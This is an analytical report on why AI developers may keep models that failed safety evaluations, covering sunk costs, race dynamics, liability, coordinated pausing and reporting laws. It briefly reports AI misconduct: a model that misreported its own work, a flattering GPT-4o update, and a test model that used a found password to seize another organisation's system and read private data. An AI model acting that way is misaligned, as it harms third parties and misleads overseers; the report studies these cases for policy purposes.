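A developer can get a more honest estimate from someone who does not know the original cost. It could ask that person whether the company would adopt this base model today if a rival offered it free, together with its full record of failed tests. Another experiment by Arkes and Blumer, in which they offered people a superior printing press for $10,000, suggests why this question is useful. Of those who had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those who had just spent the same amount on another press. A developer that has recently paid for one base model could be similarly reluctant to accept a better one.

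The reuse value also belongs to the base model, not the failed product. A developer that keeps the weights loses none of that value by ending the product, so the value doesn't justify trying to repair the product again. OpenAI's plan to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra could be sensible or a case of escalation, depending on whether the fault arose in the base.

### Evidence from AI developers

There is little direct evidence that sunk costs lead developers to keep AI models that fail safety evaluations. No well-known study has examined escalation of commitment inside an AI developer, and the companies do not publish how launches affect pay or promotion. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters that they fear unreleased models are unsafe, but that does not show why their managers continue work on those models.

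The public cases are ambiguous evidence that sunk costs keep failing models alive. Misplaced trust in good metrics explains OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update better than sunk costs do, since an update is a fairly small investment. Holden Karnofsky's remark that Anthropic's old policy created pressure to understate what models could do is closer to testimony about motives. However, he was describing a reluctance to trigger restrictions, which could arise without any sunk cost. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can stop a finished release candidate shortly before launch.

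That decision may have been easier because new versions follow quickly, so the team lost only one version and kept its product line. Escalation, if it occurs, is more likely to affect base models and whole families, because they take more money and more careers depend on them. There is no public case of a developer ending a family, which fits that explanation but could equally mean that repairs have worked.

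### Internal remedies and how they fail

The simplest remedy is to write down what result will stop the project before testing begins, when nobody has a particular failure to explain away. But whoever wrote the criteria can usually change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Developers can also get around the criteria less visibly by classifying an unwelcome result as inconclusive. They can make both harder by freezing the criteria once testing begins and requiring someone outside the project to approve any reclassification.

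Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who did not build the model or approve its budget. Dunegan, a management researcher, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. The replication in FORRT's catalogue, which had mixed results, also examined a change of responsibility. Arkes and Blumer's aircraft results suggest a partial benefit, since 85% of people would finish their own company's plane and a large majority, 64%, would still finish another company's. The new decision-maker also depends on the builders for information and may answer to the same chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards but leadership can overrule it, so the people with most invested in a model may still have the final say.

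Recording dissent can help when a few people see a problem that the metrics miss. Staff should write down their objections before the meeting, because they may soften them once they know what senior colleagues think. But recording objections changes nothing if nobody has to answer them. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts about GPT-4o and launched it anyway. The decision-maker should have to reply to each serious objection in writing. Someone should later check who was right, which is the kind of feedback Peck and colleagues recommend.

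Staff who will not object openly need a protected way to report concerns. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for anonymous reports of non-compliance and protection from retaliation, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee raise concerns about violations. Both channels are for breaches of company policy, but neither policy has a rule for abandoning a model family, so an employee who thinks another repair is a mistake may have no breach to report. The channels should explicitly cover disagreement with a decision to continue with a model.

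A board committee has authority that advisers and employees lack. OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse management's decisions on safeguards, and a Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. But directors see mostly what management shows them, and a board that approved the spending on a base model may escalate, because it has the same responsibility for the original investment as the people in whom Staw found escalation. The committee therefore needs its own access to test results and at least some members who had no part in approving the project.

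The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would make such committees more common. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could adopt all three measures and still have no rule for when to abandon a model.

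External auditors compare what a company did with what it said it would do, so they can find that a team ignored its stop criteria but have little to check if the team set none. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. A periodic audit may also come too late, after the company has made its decision and begun the next repair.

Third-party evaluators embedded in the company can see the work as it happens, and they have no money or reputation invested in the model. If they have access to the training records, they can also check the developer's count of its attempts, which an outside tester could not do. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

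Evaluators who work beside a development team depend on the company for access, and after months there they may come to share the team's hopes for the model. An evaluator who endorsed the last repair also has a reason to believe in the next one. The company could limit this by rotating evaluators between projects and bringing in someone new after each failed repair. Access alone does not let evaluators stop anything, so they also need the right to take a disagreement to the board committee without going through the managers whose model they are judging.

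## How competition, revenue and investors bear on the decision

An evaluator or a board committee can correct for a team's attachment to its model, but neither can stop a rival from releasing first. Even a developer with no sunk costs might release a model that failed its safety evaluation, because it would lose customers to a competitor by holding the model back.

### Two developers with failing models

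Suppose two developers each have a model that has failed a safety evaluation, and each must decide whether to release it anyway. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything each developer cares about, including revenue, reputation and legal costs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 6 each | 2 for the developer, 9 for the rival |
| Developer releases | 9 for the developer, 2 for the rival | 3 each |

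If the rival holds back, the developer earns 9 by releasing and 6 by holding back. If the rival releases, the developer earns 3 by releasing and 2 by holding back. Releasing is therefore the developer's better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both release and earn 3, although each would earn 6 if both held back.

A penalty for releasing a failing model reverses the result if it exceeds 3, the most a developer can gain by releasing. A penalty of 4, for example, cuts the payoffs from release to 5 and −1, so holding back is better in both cases. A penalty of 2 cuts them to 7 and 1, and each developer would still release if it expected the other to hold back. If a regulator catches only half of these releases, the penalty must exceed 6 to have the same effect.

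Developers release models several times a year, so they could also deter each other from releasing failing ones. Suppose each withholds failing models until the other releases one, after which both always release. A developer that cheats gains 3 once and loses 3 in every later round. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each round at least 50% as much as the one before. If the rival takes an extra round to discover the cheating, that threshold rises to about 71%. Restraint without a regulator therefore depends on developers finding out quickly what their rivals are doing, which is difficult when a rival uses a model only internally.

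Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that a pause by only one developer could make the world less safe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

### What developers know about their rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so at full enmity it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

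The paper shows that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger and, less obviously, that information can too. The formulas below give the winning team's safety level for two teams at full enmity whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 0% |
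| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

If a team doesn't know its own capability or its rivals', cutting corners on safety makes every race it wins less safe, but the extra speed only sometimes changes who wins. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to stay ahead of a rival that may abandon safety altogether. It can therefore take only as much care as its lead allows, which makes close races the most dangerous.

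The order of the last two rows can reverse. With half the enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. The result is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in general. It also concerns knowledge of capability, whereas rivals mostly learn about safety when a developer announces a failed honesty test. If the failed test was for dangerous abilities, they also learn how capable the model is.

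The model assumes one race with one winner. Companies that sell chatbots share a market and release new versions every few months, so losing one race harms them much less than it would in the model. The assumption fits better if developers believe that the first AI able to build its own successor will give its owner a permanent lead.

### Harm that falls on other people

Competition is not the only reason for a developer to release too readily. The earlier stopping rule assumed that the developer counts all $500m of harm from a false pass as its own loss. Suppose it expects to bear only $50m, and that everything else stays the same. Another repair is then worth, in millions of dollars:

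400p − 60 − (1 − p) × 0.13 × 50

| Failed repairs so far | Value of another attempt, counting all the harm | Value to a developer that bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$107.5m | +$137m |
| 1 | +$30m | +$69m |
| 2 | −$9m | +$35m |
| 3 | −$32m | +$15m |
| 4 | −$47.5m | +$1m |
| 5 | −$59m | −$8m |

As in the earlier example, this developer stops after five failed repairs instead of two. The three extra attempts are worth making to the developer only because other people bear most of the risk. It has judged the odds correctly, so better information or a more objective committee would not change its decision.

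The developer stops sooner if it has to pay for more of the harm. It stops after the fourth failure if it pays for about 12% of the harm, and after the third if it pays for about 38%. It stops after the second, as it should, only if it pays for at least 82%.

Competition gives the developer another reason to keep attempting repairs. Suppose that without a repaired model it would also lose $100m of business to a rival. A successful repair is then worth $500m to the developer, and one that bears a tenth of the harm stops only after the sixth failure. Even a developer that bears all of the harm would make one attempt too many, because it counts the full $100m as a loss although most of that would go to its rival.

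### What Anthropic told investors

Developers rarely say what they lose by being cautious. Anthropic had to address this in its S-1, the registration document for its share offering, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had delayed pre-training of a new frontier base model to strengthen safeguards against theft of the weights. Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

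The warning is weak evidence about the size of the cost, because companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. The press reports give no estimate of the revenue at stake. The statement that a delay took place is stronger evidence, because companies can face legal action for misstating facts in a share offering.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to overrule a decision to hold a model back. But he also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn and its money on hand at $131bn. Because Anthropic may need to raise so much more money, it has to care what investors think, even if they cannot outvote its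 founders.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond accepting embedded evaluators. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training, pause general releases and set a 14-day limit on some internal research, whether or not rivals did the same.

### One delay or two

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The October filing also mentioned a delay. Whether the two are the same affects how many times Anthropic has slowed down and what investors learned in November.

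*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, treats the two disclosures as describing the same delay, first to investors and then to the public. Several details support this. Both disclosures concern the start of pre-training for a new frontier model, and both cite the security of the weights as a reason. The filing's "more than a month" is consistent with a move from November to January. If there had also been an earlier delay, Amodei would have had good reason to mention it in an essay about Anthropic's restraint.

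There are small discrepancies in the reasons and timing given for the delay. The essay adds better alignment as a reason, while press accounts of the filing mention only theft. In the October filing, the company also said it had "recently" chosen to delay, although the original November date had not yet arrived. This could mean that Anthropic had already decided to postpone a future start, or it could refer to an earlier delay that was over by then. Neither document is reported to name the model or give exact dates.

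Anthropic very probably delayed pre-training once and disclosed that delay twice. Some coverage, including Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), confused matters by reporting that the company had "paused" training, which suggests that a run had already begun.

Anthropic's pauses in the summer were separate from the delay in pre-training, which by Amodei's account did not follow observed misbehaviour. After its models took unauthorised actions during tests, the company stopped external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one incident described in the filing, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password,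 which it used to take control of another organisation's system and access a person's private data.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Delays also set developers back further as progress speeds up. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a 12-week delay did then.

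### What moved Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, from $91.88 to $106.45. Several other things happened that day, so the rise is not clear evidence that investors reward caution.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track an index must then buy the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Other AI companies were also recovering from a sell-off, with Alphabet gaining more than 7% and the computing company CoreWeave almost 9%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic's recovery had begun earlier. Its shares had risen about 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before the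 market opened on Monday.

The timing also suggests that index funds contributed to the rise. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% in the morning, so more than half of it came later, nearer the close, when those funds needed to own the shares. But index buying does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

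The essay contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up this work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Investors who lowered their valuations of software companies may also have valued Anthropic more highly because it seemed able to do without their products.

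If the October filing described the same delay, investors had also known about it for five weeks. At most, the price shows that confirming a six-week delay did not cause a visible fall. It doesn't show how investors would react if a developer withdrew a product that was already earning money.

### Pressure from rivals, users and staff

In September 2026 Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei had just published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

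This shows that competition influences when Anthropic releases models, but not that Anthropic released one that had failed a test. Nobody has reported that any of the three did. On the other hand, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead, although only the company can know how large that lead was.

Public investors could add to the pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could judge Anthropic too slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision. Investors see the lost sales but not the benefit, because nobody can observe a harm that a company prevented.

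Users can push for a model's return as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they preferred the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because of a failed evaluation, so bringing it back did not override a safety decision. But an update to GPT-4o had been too flattering only months before, and a developer that withdraws a model for that reason should expect complaints from some of the model's users.

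Researchers and other employees at the companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were. These were fears about future decisions, not accounts of decisions the employees had seen, but they are still relevant evidence because staff see test results that outsiders do not. An Anthropic spokesperson told her the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

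### What favours caution

A developer that releases a model that failed safety evaluations also takes a legal risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that it might be unable to insure itself adequately. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Without insurance, the company would have to pay from its own assets, which should make it more careful.

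Amodei supports keeping this pressure. He argues, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not exempt them. Releasing a model after a documented failure would look very much like a lack of reasonable care. But a developer could also reduce its legal exposure by testing less or keeping poorer records.

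Liability is unlikely to make developers bear 82% of the harm. Victims may not know that an AI model was involved, or may be unable to prove it, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Liability works worst for catastrophes, which matter most, and best for moderate harms to identifiable people.

Caution also helps a company's reputation and recruitment. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and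 Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. An employer competing for such people would risk losing some of them if it released a model that it knew had failed.

Amodei's evidence for the Race to the Top is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that job candidates may praise a safety practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. More fundamentally, he objects that Anthropic also competes to build the most capable AI, so it encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. A developer that believes this has a safety argument for staying ahead, and could use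 it to justify releasing a model of doubtful safety.

Like the penalty, these rewards make holding back the better choice in the two-developer game, whatever the rival does, only if they total more than 3. They also depend on outsiders knowing what happened. Nobody outside Anthropic can check when it originally planned to start pre-training, as Tech Trenches complains, so the company could in principle get credit for a delay that did it little harm.

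### Coordinated pausing

If developers hold back only when their rivals do, an agreement to stop together is the obvious remedy. Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose one in *Coordinated pausing*:

1. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
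4. Developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme removes the payoff of 9 in the game, because a developer can no longer gain by releasing while its rival holds back. It suits dangerous capabilities better than behavioural faults. Developers use similar methods, so a capability that appears in one company's model will probably soon appear in another's. But when GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work, Anthropic had no obvious reason to pause unless its models did the same.

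The scheme also creates new incentives. A developer might choose easier tests for fear that a failure would stop the whole industry, while one that has fallen behind might welcome a failure that halts the leaders. A failed capability test also reveals how strong a model is, so the notice in step 3 could intensify the race if the pause is not binding.

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle. Part of competition authorities' job is to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to hold back products resembles a cartel even when the motive is safety. The legal risk differs between the four versions the paper discusses. In the first, each developer pauses on its own under public pressure, so there is no agreement to challenge, but developers are not bound to pause. The second is a collective agreement, which is more binding but carries more antitrust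 risk. In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants agree to pause if any model fails. This improves verification, but competitors are still agreeing to restrict their output. The fourth makes evaluation and pausing a legal duty, which largely solves the antitrust problem but requires legislation.

The companies seem aware of the difficulty. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The employees addressed their letter to the government, which could grant an exemption or impose the duty itself. Until it does, developers can safely share test methods and publish their own criteria for stopping, but they should be careful about promising each other that they will withhold products.

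### Common limits and powers to block models

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to Mills. On 30 November OpenAI asked every frontier developer to join it in committing never to build superintelligence they could not control. Tech Trenches objects that this commitment has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The objection matters because both developers in the game already prefer 6 each to 3 each, so a public promise changes nothing unless breaking it would leave a developer worse off.

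Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposals of the same day would let authorities block a model's general release, training and internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society, as long as the authorities follow a clear procedure. Authorities could also stop models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally.

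A power to block both developers' models would give each developer 6 instead of 3, so a company can sincerely want such a law and also profit from it. Covering internal use is an important strength, because a company can keep using a model that it withholds from the public.

Whether the power would work depends on details that Amodei leaves open. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts that it would be effective unless the results had consequences. He also thinks companies could satisfy a duty to assess risks with documents that reveal little. A regulator would also need its own access to test results, or it would have to rely on the developer's account of a failure when deciding whether to act.

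Anthropic had earlier promoted a much narrower power. According to Tech Trenches, which cites Politico, a draft bill the company was pitching to Congress in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The $500m false pass in the worked example would fall below the financial limit. Most failures of honesty or of staying within a task probably would too. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

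### Whether such rules favour incumbents

Critics see these proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the accusation but judges the company's leaders sincere. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let incumbents keep new competitors out. He also asks who would control the officials who could switch off a model.

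The rules could harm competition even if their supporters are sincere. Government tests and embedded evaluators cost about the same for a large developer as for a small one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic, whose share offering raised $81bn, can easily afford these costs, while a company trying to catch up would have to pay them with far less money.

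Thresholds can reduce this problem. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, but the burden would fall on a challenger just as it became large enough to compete, so the critics' objection would still apply to those firms. The exemption also creates a safety risk, since a small developer could build a dangerous model as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may eventually be necessary.

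Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successor. This would mainly slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up, so the criticism that incumbents only want to protect their position fits this proposal less well.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because the government shut down Fable 5 without publishing its evidence. A blocking power with a published standard, written reasons and a quick appeal would constrain officials more than the export controls they used in that case. The law creating that power should also require officials to apply the same standard to every developer, because blocking one company's failing model while a rival's failing model stays on sale rewards the rival for releasing it.

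## What current law requires developers to report

In the European Union and the United States, most reporting duties begin when a developer releases a model or when a model causes serious harm. These duties may not cover a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's law already apply to the largest developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

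### How EU law defines withdrawal and recall

Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have begun to use it. Removing a model from a cloud company's catalogue is therefore a withdrawal. Anthropic's decision to switch off Fable 5 for existing customers was a recall. Cancelling a model before its release probably doesn't meet either definition.

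The Act defines both terms for AI systems. It also uses them for models without giving a separate definition, and the natural reading is that they mean the same thing in both cases.

Which models the Act covers depends largely on what counts as the market. The Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This covers a free chatbot but does not seem to cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

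### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's most explicit duty to withdraw is in Article 20, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

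These two articles have limited relevance here because a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, although another company may build one on top of it. The EU has also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies to the same category of systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

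Article 55 is more relevant because it covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A failed test is not normally a serious incident, which involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

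One duty begins before release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore know that a base model exists, but the provider does not have to report each later test result.

Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may also request that a provider comply with its obligations, take measures to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an official evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The only condition on this third request is that it be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the most extreme measure, and explains that the AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate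 it.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

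Of these regimes, the Code comes closest to having a rule for stopping. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take whatever measures are needed before proceeding, which can include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Because the rule covers use, it could require a developer to stop using a failed model internally. But the developer sets the criteria and judges whether the model meets them, and the Code does not limit the number of repairs.

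Signatories must also give the AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the market, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if those reasons no longer hold. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days.

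### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are closely related. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Several duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500m. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

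Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone obtains or alters the weights without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

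Only the last can occur without harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, repeats all four almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, starts its list with the same item about weights.

California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York requires a report to a new office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

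California and New York exempt these reports from public-records law, so the public does not see them. Both states will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Illinois will do the same from 2028 and exempts some incident reports from disclosure, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill.

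Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are the only state filing that routinely covers unreleased models. California and New York require them every three months by default. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the same duty in Illinois as sending "regular" summaries. California's bill once required developers to publish such assessments, but an amendment made them confidential, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. The same set of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

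The main public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as the report. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. Lending it to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to a single vetted partner does, even during a hold on general release like Anthropic's.

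Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. For internal use, the public sees the review procedure but not the outcome. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

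SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, or use an anonymous internal channel through which the company updates them monthly on what it has done. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the law does not clearly protect an employee who only thinks a dishonest model has been repaired too many times.

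From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so they could not destroy it as soon as they withdrew the model.

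According to Willkie (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops this stronger rule and relies on transparency and reporting. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened a registration portal and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in the Attorney General's office on 17 November.

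Penalties in all three states are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1m per violation. New York can impose up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Carahsoft gives the same amounts for Illinois. For a developer with $20bn in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600m.

### Listed companies

US securities law is the only one of these regimes under which the public might learn of a failure directly from a required filing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the reports that listed companies must file. Anthropic has had these continuing reporting duties since its shares began trading in November.

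A company has four business days to report certain events on Form 8-K, such as a material cybersecurity incident. These events do not include failed safety evaluations or cancelled products. However, quarterly and annual reports must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. A failed evaluation could qualify if it delayed a product the company needed for revenue.

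Companies have no general duty to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A company could therefore say nothing about a failed model, but it could not tell investors that the model was on schedule when it knew the launch had been cancelled. The SEC can seek civil penalties for misleading statements, and investors can sue for their losses.

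The test is whether the information matters to a reasonable investor. Evidence that a small research model is very dangerous could fail that test, while a fairly minor fault might meet it if it delayed a flagship product.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer services to the public in mainland China, not to those that only develop or use the technology. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a service can influence public opinion, it needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the regulator.

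Unlike the US states, China also requires a provider that ends a service to cancel its filing within 20 working days. This requirement comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Interim Measures apply to these services. The regulator therefore learns that the service has ended, but not necessarily that it failed a safety test.

### What each regime requires

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Penalty |
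|---|---|---|---|---|---|
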